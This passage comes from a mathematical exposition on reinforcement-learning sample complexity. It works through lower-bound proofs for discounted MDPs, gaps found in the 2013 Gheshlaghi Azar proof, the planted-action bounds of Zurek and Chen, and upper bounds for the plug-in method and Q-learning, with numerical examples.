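θ = exp(−8α²t/(p(1−p))),

which is close to 1 when t is small and shrinks exponentially as t grows. Suppose that some algorithm errs by more than ε with probability at most θ/6 in M₀ and also in M₁. In M₀, its answer is then within 0.1 of 6.75 with probability at least 5/6. A standard tail bound shows that the number of survivals k falls far below its average pt with probability at most θ/3, which is at most 1/3. Both events, a good answer and a k that is not unusually low, therefore occur together with probability at least 1/2.

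Records with a low k are excluded because they are the strongest evidence against M₁, where machines survive more often. For all other records, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio is at least θ/3. Those that lead to an answer within 0.1 of 6.75 have a total probability of at least 1/2 in M₀, so their total probability in M₁ is at least half of θ/3, or θ/6. But the true value in M₁ is 6.96, so these answers are wrong by more than 0.1. With slightly more careful inequalities, the algorithm's probability of failure in M₁ is strictly above θ/6, which contradicts the assumption.

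So every algorithm fails with probability above θ/6 in at least one of the two MDPs. To bring this below δ, the number of transitions t has to be at least of order p(1−p)/α² × log(1/δ). Since 1−p is of order 1−γ and α is of order (1−γ)²ε, this is the same ratio of variance to squared difference as before. After rounding the constants, the paper gives the minimum as

ξ(ε, δ) = 6 log(1/(6δ)) / (c₁(1−γ)³ε²).

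For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is only 89 samples. In 89 steps the expected numbers of survivals in M₀ and M₁ differ by 0.4, while the actual number in each varies by about 1.8 by chance, so the learner is still very far from telling the two apart. Applying the divergence calculation for coins to the same pair of machines shows that the learner needs at least 9,400 samples. By then the expected numbers differ by about 41, and the chance variation is about 18. The theorem gives the right rate, but its constant is about a hundred times too small for this case.

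Chen and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument, in which a single machine with two states and one action is enough to produce the cube of the horizon. They use the same p and α, but they bound the divergence between the samples from the two cases instead of tracking the likelihood ratio sample by sample. If the learner draws at most 0.003/((1−γ)³ε²) samples from each state, any estimate is off by more than ε with probability above 0.1 in one of the two cases. For ε = 0.1, this limit is 300 samples at γ = 0.9 and 300,000 at γ = 0.99.

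### From one pair to N pairs

It remains to show that N pairs need about N times as many samples as one, and that each pair needs slightly more than it would alone. There are KL = N/3 machines. If the algorithm draws fewer than (N/6) × ξ(ε, δ) samples in total, at least half of the machines (N/6) get at most ξ(ε, δ) samples each, since otherwise the total would be larger. This holds however the algorithm distributes its samples, even if it decides as it goes along.

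For each of these machines, the one-pair argument gives a probability of error above δ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues then argue that it is enough to consider algorithms that estimate the value of each machine from that machine's samples alone. Their reason is that samples from different machines are independent, so those from one carry no extra information about the value of another. For such algorithms, they continue, errors on different machines are independent once one knows how many samples each machine received. The probability that all N/6 estimates are right is then at most (1−δ)^(N/6), so the probability of at least one error is at least

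1 − (1−δ)^(N/6) ≥ δN/12,

as long as δN/6 is at most 1.

The theorem concerns this overall probability of failure. To keep it below a target δ′, the algorithm must err on each machine with probability at most about 12δ′/N. With N = 3,000 and δ′ = 0.05, that is 0.0002 per machine. Replacing δ with 12δ′/N in ξ turns log(1/(6δ)) into log(N/(72δ′)), which gives c₂ = 72. In the example, the logarithm rises from 1.2 to 6.7, so each machine needs between five and six times as many samples as it would alone. Multiplying ξ by N/6 gives the bound in Theorem 3.

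The extra log N corresponds to the log K for estimating K coins. Zurek and Chen later challenged this step from one pair to N pairs. Their objections concern the factor N and the N inside the logarithm. They don't affect the one-pair argument or the cube of the horizon that comes from it.

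## Gaps found in the proof, and the lower bounds that stand

In an appendix to their November 2026 paper, Zurek and Chen describe two gaps in the lemma that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use to extend their argument from one state-action pair to N pairs. The first gap is that the claimed bound is false for the MDPs in the proof, so better inequalities cannot fix it. The rate still holds for slightly different MDPs, though the size of the logarithm is uncertain in some settings.

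### One parameter for all the machines

The lemma covers only algorithms that estimate each machine's value from that machine's samples alone, and the stated reason is that the samples are independent. But all the machines in M₀ share one survival probability, and all those in M₁ share another, so a breakdown of any one machine is evidence about all of them.

A learner that knows this can ignore all the machines but one. With 1,000 machines (3,000 state-action pairs), γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a learner that samples the first machine 20,000 times should see about 741 breakdowns in M₀ and 653 in M₁, give or take 26. If it answers 6.75 for every machine when it counts more than 695 breakdowns, and 6.96 otherwise, it is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time in either case. Yet the theorem's minimum for δ = 0.05 is 249,000 samples. With three million pairs, 20,000 samples are still enough, but the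 theorem's minimum rises to about 505 million.

Considering the rest of the class does not yield a bound that grows with N. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the class so that all the machines in any one MDP depend on a single number, and a learner can always pool its samples to estimate that number, so such a bound requires a different class.

### Sample counts that carry information

The other gap would remain even if each machine had its own parameter and the algorithm never pooled data across machines. The proof multiplies the machines' probabilities of being right, conditional on their sample counts. This is valid under oblivious sampling when the estimates use separate samples, because the counts are fixed in advance. Under adaptive sampling, the counts depend on the outcomes, so conditioning on the counts changes the distribution of the outcomes.

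The proof needs the probability of making no error, conditional on the sample counts, to be at most the product of the probabilities of being right about each item. A two-coin example shows that this can fail. Suppose each coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a learner has to say which side is more likely for each. It tosses both coins once, stops if the results agree, and tosses the second coin again if they differ. For each coin, it then names the side it saw last. If each coin was tossed only once, either both landed heads, which had probability 0.36, or both landed tails, which had probability 0.16. Given those counts, the learner is right about each coin with probability 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. It is also right about both with probability 0.69, because it is either right twice or wrong twice, whereas the product is only 0.48.

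Conditioning on the counts can also make the bound fail for a single machine. If a learner runs a machine until it breaks, a count of 27 means 26 survivals followed by a breakdown, whatever the machine's survival probability. The one-pair argument applies only when the number of samples is fixed in advance, so it does not cover this case.

### A repair for estimating Q*

Zurek and Chen prove a separate bound for policies rather than trying to repair the theorem. For Q*, though, a fairly short argument recovers the original rate, even with adaptive sampling.

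Give each machine its own survival probability, p or p + α, and let a fair coin decide which. To estimate every value to within ε, the learner must now get all N/3 settings right. Given the full record of samples, its uncertainty about one machine is independent of its uncertainty about the others. This holds however it chose the samples, because each choice depends only on outcomes that are already in the record. (The published proof conditions on the counts alone, which is what creates the dependence.)

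Let e be the remaining probability that the learner's best guess about a particular machine is wrong. The probability that all the guesses are right is the product of the factors 1 − e over all machines. To keep this product near 1 − δ, the values of e must add up to roughly δ, or about 3δ/N per machine. Getting that close to certainty about one machine takes evidence of about log(N/(3δ)), measured on the same scale as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A sample supplies evidence of order (1−γ)³ε² on average, whichever machine the learner picks. The total is therefore of order

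N log(N/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²),

as in the 2013 theorem. With constants included, the 1,000 machines in the example require at least 18 million samples on average, about 70 times the published minimum.

This repair, like the original proof, uses MDPs with few actions per state on average, so it does not settle the lower bound when every state has many actions.

### Adaptive bounds for policies

Every policy is optimal in the 2013 problems, so no repair of that proof can produce a lower bound for finding a policy. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019) proved such a bound in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* while studying a different question. They ask how many samples of the true MDP a learner still needs when it fully knows an approximate model, whose transition probabilities and rewards differ from the true ones by at most a known amount.

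The approximate model helps by ruling out actions that cannot be optimal. If it rates all actions in each state as equally good, it rules out none, and the learner needs samples of the same order as if it had started from scratch. A learner without the model has less information, so the lower bound applies to it as well:

SA log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²),

up to a constant, where SA stands for the total number of actions in states that offer a choice.

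Feng and colleagues use the same layout of choices, working machines and broken machines as the 2013 paper, but each machine has its own survival probability. In the base problem, the first action in every state leads to a machine worth 2ε more than the next-best machines. Each variant improves one of the other machines until it is worth at least 2ε more than the first. Mannor and Tsitsiklis used essentially the same design for coins. Unless the learner samples that other machine about log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) times on average in the base problem, it will choose the first action too often in the variant.

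This proof has neither gap. Samples from one machine give no information about another's survival probability, and the proof adds up expected sample counts, which is valid even when the counts depend on each other. The bound therefore also applies to algorithms that sample adaptively. It requires δ below 1/40 and a sufficiently small ε, and it covers policies that choose one action per state without randomizing.

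The lower bound from this method has a smaller logarithm because the method compares the base problem with one variant at a time, so it cannot show that many chances of error make each decision harder. The method also works for estimating Q*, because improving a competitor raises the value of choosing it by at least 4ε, and an estimate accurate to within ε would reveal the change.

*Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (Sidford, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes an alternative, which is to derive the lower bound for finding a policy from a lower bound for estimating values. Suppose an algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy from Z samples. The learner can then estimate the optimal values by evaluating that policy with about S/((1−γ)³ε²) more samples, up to logarithms. If estimating those values takes at least SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples in total,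 Z must be at least the difference between these two amounts.

The subtraction gives a positive lower bound only when A is larger than the logarithmic factors in the number of samples needed for evaluation. If those factors come to 10, the argument proves nothing for an MDP with ten actions per state, ignoring constants. Zurek and Chen add that the reduction requires adaptive sampling, because the choice of which actions to evaluate depends on the policy found first. The reduction also does not give a sharp logarithm. Sidford and colleagues quote a policy bound with log(SA/δ) in their introduction, but the reduction in their appendix yields only the rate without it. Zurek and Chen give the number of samples for evaluation as order SA instead of S, which is probably a mistake, since the subtraction would then prove nothing for any A.

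A more serious problem is that Sidford and colleagues take the lower bound for estimating values from the 2013 paper. That theorem could not support the reduction even if its proof had no gaps. The reduction needs a value-estimation bound for MDPs with many actions per state, but the theorem's hard MDPs have so few that evaluating a policy takes about as many samples as the lower bound itself.

### Zurek and Chen's planted action

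Theorem 4.5 of Zurek and Chen covers finding a policy with oblivious sampling, and its bound includes the larger logarithm. The hard MDPs have S − 1 working states and one broken state, which earns no reward and is never left. Each of the A actions in a working state earns a reward of 1, then either stays in that state or moves to the broken state. The actions differ only in their probability of staying.

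Let ε′ = (1−γ)²ε. The first action in each working state is a baseline that stays with probability γ + ε′/2. The other actions stay with probability γ, except for one "planted" action in one state, which stays with probability γ + ε′. The planted action can be any of the A − 1 non-baseline actions in any of the S − 1 working states, so the family has m = (S−1)(A−1) MDPs. The table shows the numbers for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1.

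| Action | Probability of staying | Value of always taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.910 | 5.52 |
| Baseline | 0.905 | 5.39 |
| Any other | 0.900 | 5.26 |

A good policy has to take the planted action where there is one and the baseline action everywhere else. Always taking an action that stays with probability q has value 1/(1−γq). For γ ≥ ½, this value increases with q at a rate of at least 2/(9(1−γ)²) over the relevant range, so reducing the probability of staying by ε′/2 lowers the value by at least ε/9. A randomized policy that takes the best action with probability less than 2/3 in some working state loses more than a third of ε/9, or ε/27.

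Any policy within ε/27 of optimal therefore reveals the planted action's location, because the planted action is the only non-baseline action that the policy takes with probability at least 2/3. Zurek and Chen call the rule that picks out this action a decoder. If an algorithm finds such a policy with probability at least 1−δ on every MDP in the family, the decoder correctly identifies the planted action's location with at least the same probability.

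The logarithm of SA comes from the number of possible wrong answers. Suppose that pair j is the planted one. The decoder can name only one pair, so the probabilities of all m − 1 wrong answers add up to at most δ, and a typical wrong answer k has probability of only about δ/(m−1). If k is planted instead, the decoder must name it with probability at least 1−δ. The samples have to produce this jump, so their divergence between the two MDPs must be large. Averaged over k, it must be at least

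⅓ log(m/(2δ)).

The available divergence is limited. The MDPs with j and k planted differ only in those two pairs, and each sample from either contributes at most 4ε′²/(1−γ), which equals 4(1−γ)³ε². With n_j and n_k samples from the two pairs, the total is at most 4(1−γ)³ε²(n_j + n_k). Now add up these limits over all m(m−1) ordered choices of j and k. Each sample count appears 2(m−1) times, so

8(m−1)(1−γ)³ε² Σ n_j ≥ ⅓ m(m−1) log(m/(2δ)).

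Dividing through gives at least m log(m/(2δ))/(24(1−γ)³ε²) samples. Since m is at least SA/4, accuracy ε/27 requires at least

(SA/96) × log(SA/(8δ))/((1−γ)³ε²)

samples. The theorem holds for S ≥ 2, A ≥ 3, γ ≥ ½, δ ≤ ¼ and ε up to half the effective horizon.

Applying the lower bound to a target accuracy of 0.1 requires setting ε = 2.7. With 300 states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bound is then about 38,000 samples, or 13 per state-action pair. Zurek and Chen's upper bound for the plug-in method is roughly 150 million times larger in this example, although it has the same form and matches the lower bound "up to constant factors".

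The last summation depends on oblivious sampling because it uses the same counts n_j for every MDP in the family. An adaptive learner could spread a few samples widely and then concentrate on whichever action looked planted. The count for pair k would then be high precisely when k was planted, so the sum would no longer give a useful bound on the total.

### A similar proof in the 2026 monograph

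Zurek and Chen write that, to the best of their knowledge, their discounted lower bound is the first to capture the logarithm of SA. The monograph by Chen and colleagues, dated 2 November 2026, also contains such a bound. It does not mention the gaps in the 2013 proof, but it gives a separate proof. If the learner draws at most a small constant times log(SA)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples from each state-action pair, then on some MDP it fails with probability at least 1/4. The theorem covers both finding a deterministic policy and estimating Q*.

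The hard MDPs resemble Zurek and Chen's. In a working state, the best action keeps the agent there with probability p + α, and every other action does so with probability p. One MDP has the same best action in every state, and each of the others has a different best action in exactly one state. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can tell which of many distributions produced the data when the divergences between them are small. The argument for policies is sound. Choosing a wrong action in some state lowers the value by more than 2ε, so a sufficiently good policy identifies the MDP.

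The argument for Q* also has a gap. Chen and colleagues assign each inferior action the value of taking it forever, 1/(1−γp), but Q* is the value of taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the best action is worth 7.73, always taking an inferior one is worth 7.50, and taking an inferior one only once is worth 7.70. The difference in Q* is therefore 0.03, not 0.23, so an estimate accurate to within 0.1 need not show which action is best. Without any data, an algorithm could answer 7.73 for every action in a working state and zero for the broken state, and it would be accurate to within 0.04 on the whole family.

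The claim about Q* is still correct up to constants, but its proof needs different MDPs. Zurek and Chen's family of MDPs works if one adds an MDP with no planted action. Planting an action raises the optimal value of its state by at least ε/9, from 5.39 to 5.52 in the table, so an estimate of Q* with error below ε/18 would show whether any action is planted.

Suppose that the planted action, if there is one, is equally likely to be in any of the m places, and that the learner draws n samples from every pair. When there is no planted action, the likelihood ratio of the data with one to the data without one, averaged over the m places, has mean 1 and variance at most (exp(2(1−γ)³ε²n) − 1)/m. Until n reaches log(m)/(4(1−γ)³ε²), the variance is below 1/√m, which is too small for any test to be right more than 75 per cent of the time both with and without a planted action. If an oblivious learner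 samples some pairs more than others, one can hide the planted action among the half with the fewest samples, which weakens the bound by a constant factor. Comparing the MDP without a planted action with one variant at a time adds the log(1/δ) term.

### Which bounds hold

For adaptive learners that must output a policy, the right logarithm lies between log(1/δ) and log(SA/δ). For 3,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, these are 3 and 11. At least some of the larger logarithm probably comes from oblivious sampling. With one working state, Zurek and Chen's MDPs amount to a choice among A coins, and median elimination can find a good coin without the log A. But with many states, the learner must get many separate decisions right, so some dependence on S seems likely to remain.

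All the bounds in the table are of order SA/((1−γ)³ε²) times the logarithm shown, with N in place of SA where noted.

| Task | Sampling | Logarithm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Oblivious | log(SA/δ) | Proved by Zurek and Chen; Chen and colleagues prove the case of failure probability 1/4 for deterministic policies |
| Policy | Adaptive | log(1/δ) | Proved by Feng and colleagues for δ below 1/40 |
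| Policy | Adaptive | log(SA/δ) | Open |
| Q* | Oblivious | log(SA/δ) | Proved by the planted-action argument above; the proofs of 2013 and of Chen and colleagues have gaps |
| Q* | Adaptive | log(1/δ) | Proved, using the MDPs of Feng and colleagues |
| Q* | Adaptive | log(N/δ), few actions per state | Proved by the repair above, with a separate parameter for each machine; the 2013 proof has gaps |
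| Q* | Adaptive | log(SA/δ), many actions per state | Open |

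## Algorithms that match the lower bound

The plug-in method reaches the rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²) without modification. Proving this for every useful value of ε took more than a decade. Most of the difficulty arose because the method uses the same data to choose its policy and to evaluate policies.

### The plug-in method

As in the operator's example, the plug-in method draws n next states for each of the SA state-action pairs, estimates the transition probabilities P̂ by counting, and computes an optimal policy π̂ for the estimated MDP. The last step can use any planning algorithm, even an approximate one. Theorem 4.1 of Zurek and Chen covers every policy whose value in the estimated MDP is within 1/((1−γ)n) of the best value there, a tolerance of 0.001 for γ = 0.9 and n = 10,000. According to Chen and colleagues, value iteration reaches this tolerance in on the order of log(n/(1−γ))/(1−γ) passes.

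The theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ, all these policies lose at most

37 √( log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³n) )

from any state in the true MDP. The same bound applies to the largest error in Q̂*, the optimal action-values of the estimated MDP. Setting the expression equal to ε and solving for n gives the number of samples per pair quoted in the background section, for any ε up to the effective horizon.

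### From the fourth power of the horizon to the third

Consider a policy π that someone fixed before any sampling. Its true value V^π and its value V̂^π in the estimated MDP each satisfy a Bellman equation. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

V̂^π − V^π = γ(P̂ − P)V^π + γP̂(V̂^π − V^π).

Here P and P̂ are the transitions under π, and multiplying either by a value function gives the expected value of the next state. The first term on the right is the error from a single step, and the second is the discounted total error from the next state on. So the total error is a discounted sum of one-step errors along the paths the policy takes in the estimated MDP.

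The older analyses bounded each one-step error with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the next state's value. This leads to the fourth power, as in Jamieson's derivation. Bernstein's inequality instead uses the standard deviation σ of the next state's value, and bounds the error by about σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n) plus a term that shrinks faster, as 1/n.

The difference is large for the machines in the lower-bound proofs, which give a reward of 1 per step until they break permanently. With γ = 0.9 and a survival probability of 0.9, the next state is worth either 5.26 or 0, with a standard deviation of 1.58. An analysis based on Hoeffding's inequality effectively uses a standard deviation of 5, half the range of possible values from 0 to 10. The resulting noise in the machine's estimated value is about 7.5/√n, but the Hoeffding analysis puts it at 45/√n and so overstates the number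 of samples by a factor of 36. When γ and the survival probability are both 0.99, the factor is about 400. Making the horizon ten times as long therefore increases the overstatement about tenfold, which is the superfluous factor of 1/(1−γ).

A general proof needs more than Bernstein's inequality, because in some MDPs the next state's value does vary over nearly the whole range. A step that leads to heaven or hell with equal probability is an example. But after that step nothing uncertain remains, and the total-variance argument turns this observation into a bound. Let Σ(s) be the variance of the total discounted reward from state s under π. It obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

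Σ(s) = γ² Var(V^π(s′)) + γ² E[Σ(s′)].

The first term is the variance from the random choice of next state, and the second is the average variance from later steps. Both are multiplied by γ² because variances scale with the square of the rewards. For the machine at γ = 0.9, the variance of the next state's value is 2.49, and solving the equation gives Σ = 7.45.

The effective horizon is H = 1/(1−γ). The total discounted reward lies between 0 and H, so Σ can't exceed H². Unrolling the equation shows that Σ is a discounted sum of the one-step variances along the path, so their total is at most about H². If each of H steps could have the maximum variance, the total would be H³.

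The error bound involves the sum of the standard deviations. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, H standard deviations whose squares add up to H² have a sum of at most √(H × H²), or H^(3/2). *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) gives the discounted version as √(2/(1−γ)³). Dividing this by √n and setting the result equal to ε gives n of order 1/((1−γ)³ε²). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used this argument for their 2012 upper bound, and Zurek and Chen trace the idea to Sobel (1982).

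The errors add up along paths of the estimated MDP, but the variance equation refers to the true one. The two hardly differ when n is large. For small n, Chen and colleagues treat the one-step standard deviations as the rewards of a new evaluation problem. The mismatch is then that problem's estimation error, so the same argument applies again. After about log(1/(1−γ)) rounds (six at γ = 0.99), the remaining mismatch is negligible, and the bound holds for n as small as order 1/(1−γ), up to logarithmic factors.

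### Why good values did not at once give a good policy

The 2012 bound applies to estimating Q*. Using Singh and Yee's factor of 2/(1−γ) to extend it to finding a near-optimal policy would raise the exponent of 1/(1−γ) from 3 to 5.

Singh and Yee's bound allows for any pattern of errors in the estimates, including one that misleads the policy at every step. The plug-in estimates are more orderly than that, because they are the exact optimal values of some MDP. This permits a direct comparison between the plug-in policy π̂ and the optimal policy π*. Since π̂ is optimal in the estimated MDP, it scores at least as high there as π*, and therefore

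V* − V^π̂ ≤ (V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The loss is at most the sum of two evaluation errors. Each error already covers the whole horizon, so adding them introduces no further factor of 1/(1−γ). The first, the error in evaluating π*, is easy to bound because π* does not depend on the samples.

The second is the problem, because the planner tends to choose actions that looked better in the samples than they are. In the example of the machine that can run slow or fast, the operator chooses to run fast only after seeing at most two breakdowns in ten runs. The estimated breakdown probability is then at most 0.2, although the true probability is 0.5, and the fast policy's estimated value is at least 8.47, although its true value is 6.90. Ten runs would often give a much more accurate estimate of that policy's value, but not when the operator adopts it.

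The problem is the term (P̂ − P)V̂*, where V̂* is the optimal value function of the estimated MDP. Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply directly to this term because V̂* depends on the samples used to compute P̂.

A crude remedy is to require the inequality to hold for all policies at once. With 100 states and ten actions there are 10¹⁰⁰ policies, so the logarithm in the bound grows from about 7, for 1,000 state-action pairs, to 230. In general, the logarithm becomes proportional to S, and the total number of samples becomes proportional to S²A. In 2013, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a more careful version whose bound is proportional to S, but it holds only for very small ε.

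### Absorbing MDPs

Agarwal and colleagues separated the values from the samples with what they call an absorbing MDP. For a state s and a number u, they change the estimated MDP so that the process never leaves s once it gets there and earns (1−γ)u at every step there, which makes the value of s exactly u. The rest of the MDP stays the same. The optimal values of the changed MDP, V̂_u, do not depend on the samples drawn from s, so for a fixed u Bernstein's inequality applies to (P̂ − P)V̂_u at s.

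If u equals V̂*(s), then V̂_u equals V̂* in every state. For example, if the operator saw two breakdowns in ten fast runs, the estimated value of the working state is 8.47. If we replace that state with one that gives a reward of 0.847 per step forever, the broken state is still worth 0.9 × 8.47 ≈ 7.63, because its value depends only on the value of the working state. The samples from s therefore affect V̂* in the other states only through the number V̂*(s).

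That number is unknown in advance, but a grid of candidate values can cover its possible range. V̂_u changes by at most as much as u does, so a grid point close to V̂*(s) gives nearly the right values. The inequality must then hold at every grid point, which adds the logarithm of the number of points to the bound.

Agarwal and colleagues keep the grid small by first using Hoeffding's inequality to show that V̂*(s) lies within about 1/((1−γ)²√n) of V*(s). Covering this interval finely enough takes 1/(1−γ)² points regardless of n, or 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The grid increases the logarithmic factor from log(SA/δ) to log(SA/((1−γ)δ)).

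Their proof works only for n above order 1/(1−γ)², up to logarithms. The total-variance argument concerns the variance of V^π̂, but Bernstein's inequality supplies the variance of V̂*. Replacing one with the other adds the difference between the two value functions, which is the very error they want to bound. They end up with an inequality of the form

error ≤ main term + α × error, with α of order 1/((1−γ)√n).

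This limits the error only if α is below 1.

### Bellman residual bracketing

Zurek and Chen keep the absorbing MDPs but replace the grid with a fixed number of points. They consider one state-action pair (s, a) at a time. If the estimated MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't take action a in state s, then deleting a from s leaves V̂* unchanged. The optimal values after the deletion don't depend on the samples from (s, a), so Bernstein's inequality applies directly.

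The harder case is when the optimal policy does take a. For each candidate value u of state s, they define two Bellman residuals, which measure how far u is from satisfying the Bellman equation at s:

φ(u) = (u − r)/γ − P V̂_u and φ̂(u) = (u − r)/γ − P̂ V̂_u.

The residual φ uses the pair's true transition probabilities, and φ̂ uses the estimated ones. Let û be the estimated value V̂*(s), where φ̂ is zero. Subtracting the residuals at û gives φ(û) = (P̂ − P)V̂*. This is the troublesome error, so bounding it only requires locating û.

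For the fast action of the two-state machine, φ(u) is 0.161u − 1.111, which is zero at the true value of 6.90. After two breakdowns in ten runs, φ̂(u) is 0.131u − 1.111, which is zero at û = 8.47. At û, φ equals 0.25, which is the one-step error from putting 0.3 too much probability on a state that is worth 0.85 more than the other.

Both residuals increase with u, because raising u by 1 adds 1/γ to the first term and subtracts at most 1 through the second. Suppose the operator fixes an endpoint, say 8.5, before looking at the data. If φ̂(8.5) is positive, then û is below 8.5, so φ(û) is below φ(8.5), which is 0.26. The operator can therefore bound φ(û), even though û depends on the data, by checking φ̂ at one fixed point. With ten runs, φ̂(8.5) is positive whenever there are at least two breakdowns, which has probability 98.9 per cent.

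In general, the proof uses a lower endpoint where φ = −B and an upper endpoint where φ = B, where B is Bernstein's bound on the one-step error. With high probability, φ̂ has the same sign as φ at both endpoints, so û lies between them and the error is at most B in absolute value. The proof needs no grid whose size depends on γ or ε, so the logarithm shrinks to log(SA/δ).

Zurek and Chen must still compare the variance at each endpoint with the variance at û. They bound the change in standard deviation by γ/(2√(1−γ)) times the change in φ, which works for n down to order 1/(1−γ), again up to logarithms. Using the distance between the two values of u would again require n above order 1/(1−γ)². A simpler way of splitting up the total error removes the other obstacle, the inequality with the error on both sides.

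### Burn-in and the range of ε

Each of these proofs holds only for ε up to some limit, which is equivalent to requiring a minimum number of samples, called the burn-in. Substituting the largest permitted ε into 1/((1−γ)³ε²) gives the burn-in.

Sidford and colleagues were the first to find policies at the optimal rate without a burn-in that grows like S²A. They changed the algorithm instead of the analysis, using a form of value iteration that keeps the variance of its estimates low. Gen Li and colleagues (2020) then covered the full range of ε with two modified plug-in methods. One adds small random perturbations to the rewards to break near-ties between actions, so that a slight change to the estimated MDP doesn't change its optimal policy. The other uses a more conservative planner. In 2025 Zurek and Chen showed that the plug-in method needs neither modification.

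The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The last two columns are for 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, where the largest possible value is 100.

| Source | Method | Largest ε | Burn-in per pair | Largest ε, example | Burn-in, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues (2013) | Plug-in | √(1/((1−γ)S)) | S/(1−γ)² | 0.1 | 100 million |
| Sidford and colleagues | Variance-reduced value iteration | 1 | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1 | 1 million |
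| Agarwal and colleagues | Plug-in | √(1/(1−γ)) | 1/(1−γ)² | 10 | 10,000 |
| Gen Li and colleagues | Plug-in, perturbed rewards or conservative planner | 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 100 | 100 |
| Zurek and Chen (2025 and 2026) | Plug-in | 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 100 | 100 |

Large values of ε matter in practice. In the example, ε = 10 is a tenth of the largest possible value and a sensible first target, and the optimal rate requires 10,000 samples per pair to reach it. Someone relying on the 2013 theorem would have to draw 100 million per pair, because the theorem does not guarantee the optimal rate for smaller sample sizes.

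The last burn-in cannot get any smaller, because Chen and colleagues note that finding a policy better than a random guess requires n of order 1/(1−γ). For example, ten samples usually can't distinguish a machine that breaks about once in a hundred steps from one that breaks half as often, since most such samples will show no breakdown for either machine.

The logarithmic factors improved along with the range. The bound of Gen Li and colleagues contains log(SA/((1−γ)εδ)), the 2025 bound for the unmodified method contains the cube of that logarithm, and the 2026 theorem contains log(SA/δ). For 1,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the cube is about 3,050 and log(SA/δ) is 9.9. The 2026 bound is the first over the full range to grow exactly like 1/ε² when everything else stays fixed.

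### Methods that store no model

The plug-in method has to keep the estimated transition probabilities, up to 100,000 of them for 100 states and ten actions. Model-free methods keep only the value estimates, one per pair, or 1,000 in this case. The best known is Q-learning. In each round it draws one next state s′ for every pair and updates

Q(s, a) ← (1−η) Q(s, a) + η (r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

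where the learning rate η sets how far each new sample moves the estimate.

Q-learning saves memory but needs more samples than the lower bound. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any ε up to the effective horizon, it estimates Q* to within ε from SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier theorem by Gen Li and colleagues, which the monograph reproduces, shows that Q-learning does need the fourth power. They constructed an MDP with four states and two actions on which, after T rounds, the mean squared error of the estimated optimal value in some state is at least of order 1/((1−γ)⁴T log²T). The theorem covers constant learning rates and the usual declining ones, with all estimates starting at zero.

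The cause is the maximum in the update. The hard MDP has a state with two equally good actions, and the maximum of their noisy estimates is on average higher than their true value. The size of this bias depends on the learning rate. Each round shrinks the initial error only by a factor of 1 − η(1−γ), so η must be of order 1/((1−γ)T) or more to remove most of that error within T rounds. At that rate, an estimate effectively averages over only the last 1/η rounds, or about (1−γ)T of them.

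In this MDP the variance of the next state's value is of order 1/(1−γ), so the noise in each action's estimate is of order 1/((1−γ)√T). Taking the maximum over actions turns this noise into an upward bias of the same order, which recurs at every step and adds up to 1/((1−γ)²√T) over the horizon. Squaring this gives the lower bound, apart from the logarithm. With one action per state there is no maximum, and the noise cancels over successive rounds. Chen and colleagues show that temporal-difference learning, the corresponding method for evaluating a fixed policy, attains the third power of 1/(1−γ) over the full range of ε.

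Both theorems are about estimating values. Overestimating two equally good actions does not make a policy worse, so the lower bound does not prove that Q-learning needs the fourth power to find a good policy. The upper bound does not prove that the fourth power is enough, either. Combined with Singh and Yee's factor, it guarantees a good policy with the sixth power.

Variance-reduced Q-learning, which Martin Wainwright analysed in 2019, removes the extra factor for value estimates. It works in epochs. At the start of each epoch, it freezes the current estimate as a reference and uses a large batch of samples to compute one accurate Bellman update of that reference. It then uses each new sample only to estimate the difference between the updates of the current estimate and the reference. This difference has little noise because the current estimate is close to the reference. The noise falls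 from epoch to epoch as the reference improves.

Chen and colleagues report that this method is optimal for ε up to 1, which corresponds to a burn-in of 1/(1−γ)³ samples per pair. They also write that no model-free algorithm is known to be optimal when ε is much larger than 1, and they take this as a sign of an inherent weakness. However, this observation concerns only existing algorithms and proofs. The lower bound for Q-learning covers one algorithm with particular learning rates, not all model-free methods.

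### What "up to constant factors" hides

Zurek and Chen's upper bound matches their lower bound for oblivious sampling up to constant factors. For 100 states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a target error of 0.1, the upper bound is

1,000 × 37² × log(320,000) / (0.1³ × 0.1²) ≈ 1.74 trillion samples.

The lower bound, which is for accuracy ε/27 and so again uses ε = 2.7, is

(1,000/96) × log(2,500) / (0.1³ × 2.7²) ≈ 11,200 samples.

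That is 1.7 billion samples per pair, compared with eleven. The ratio, about 155 million, is the product of 37², 96, 27² and a factor of 1.6 from the different logarithms. These numbers come from inequalities that the proofs use because they are convenient and hold in every case, and they don't describe properties of decision processes.

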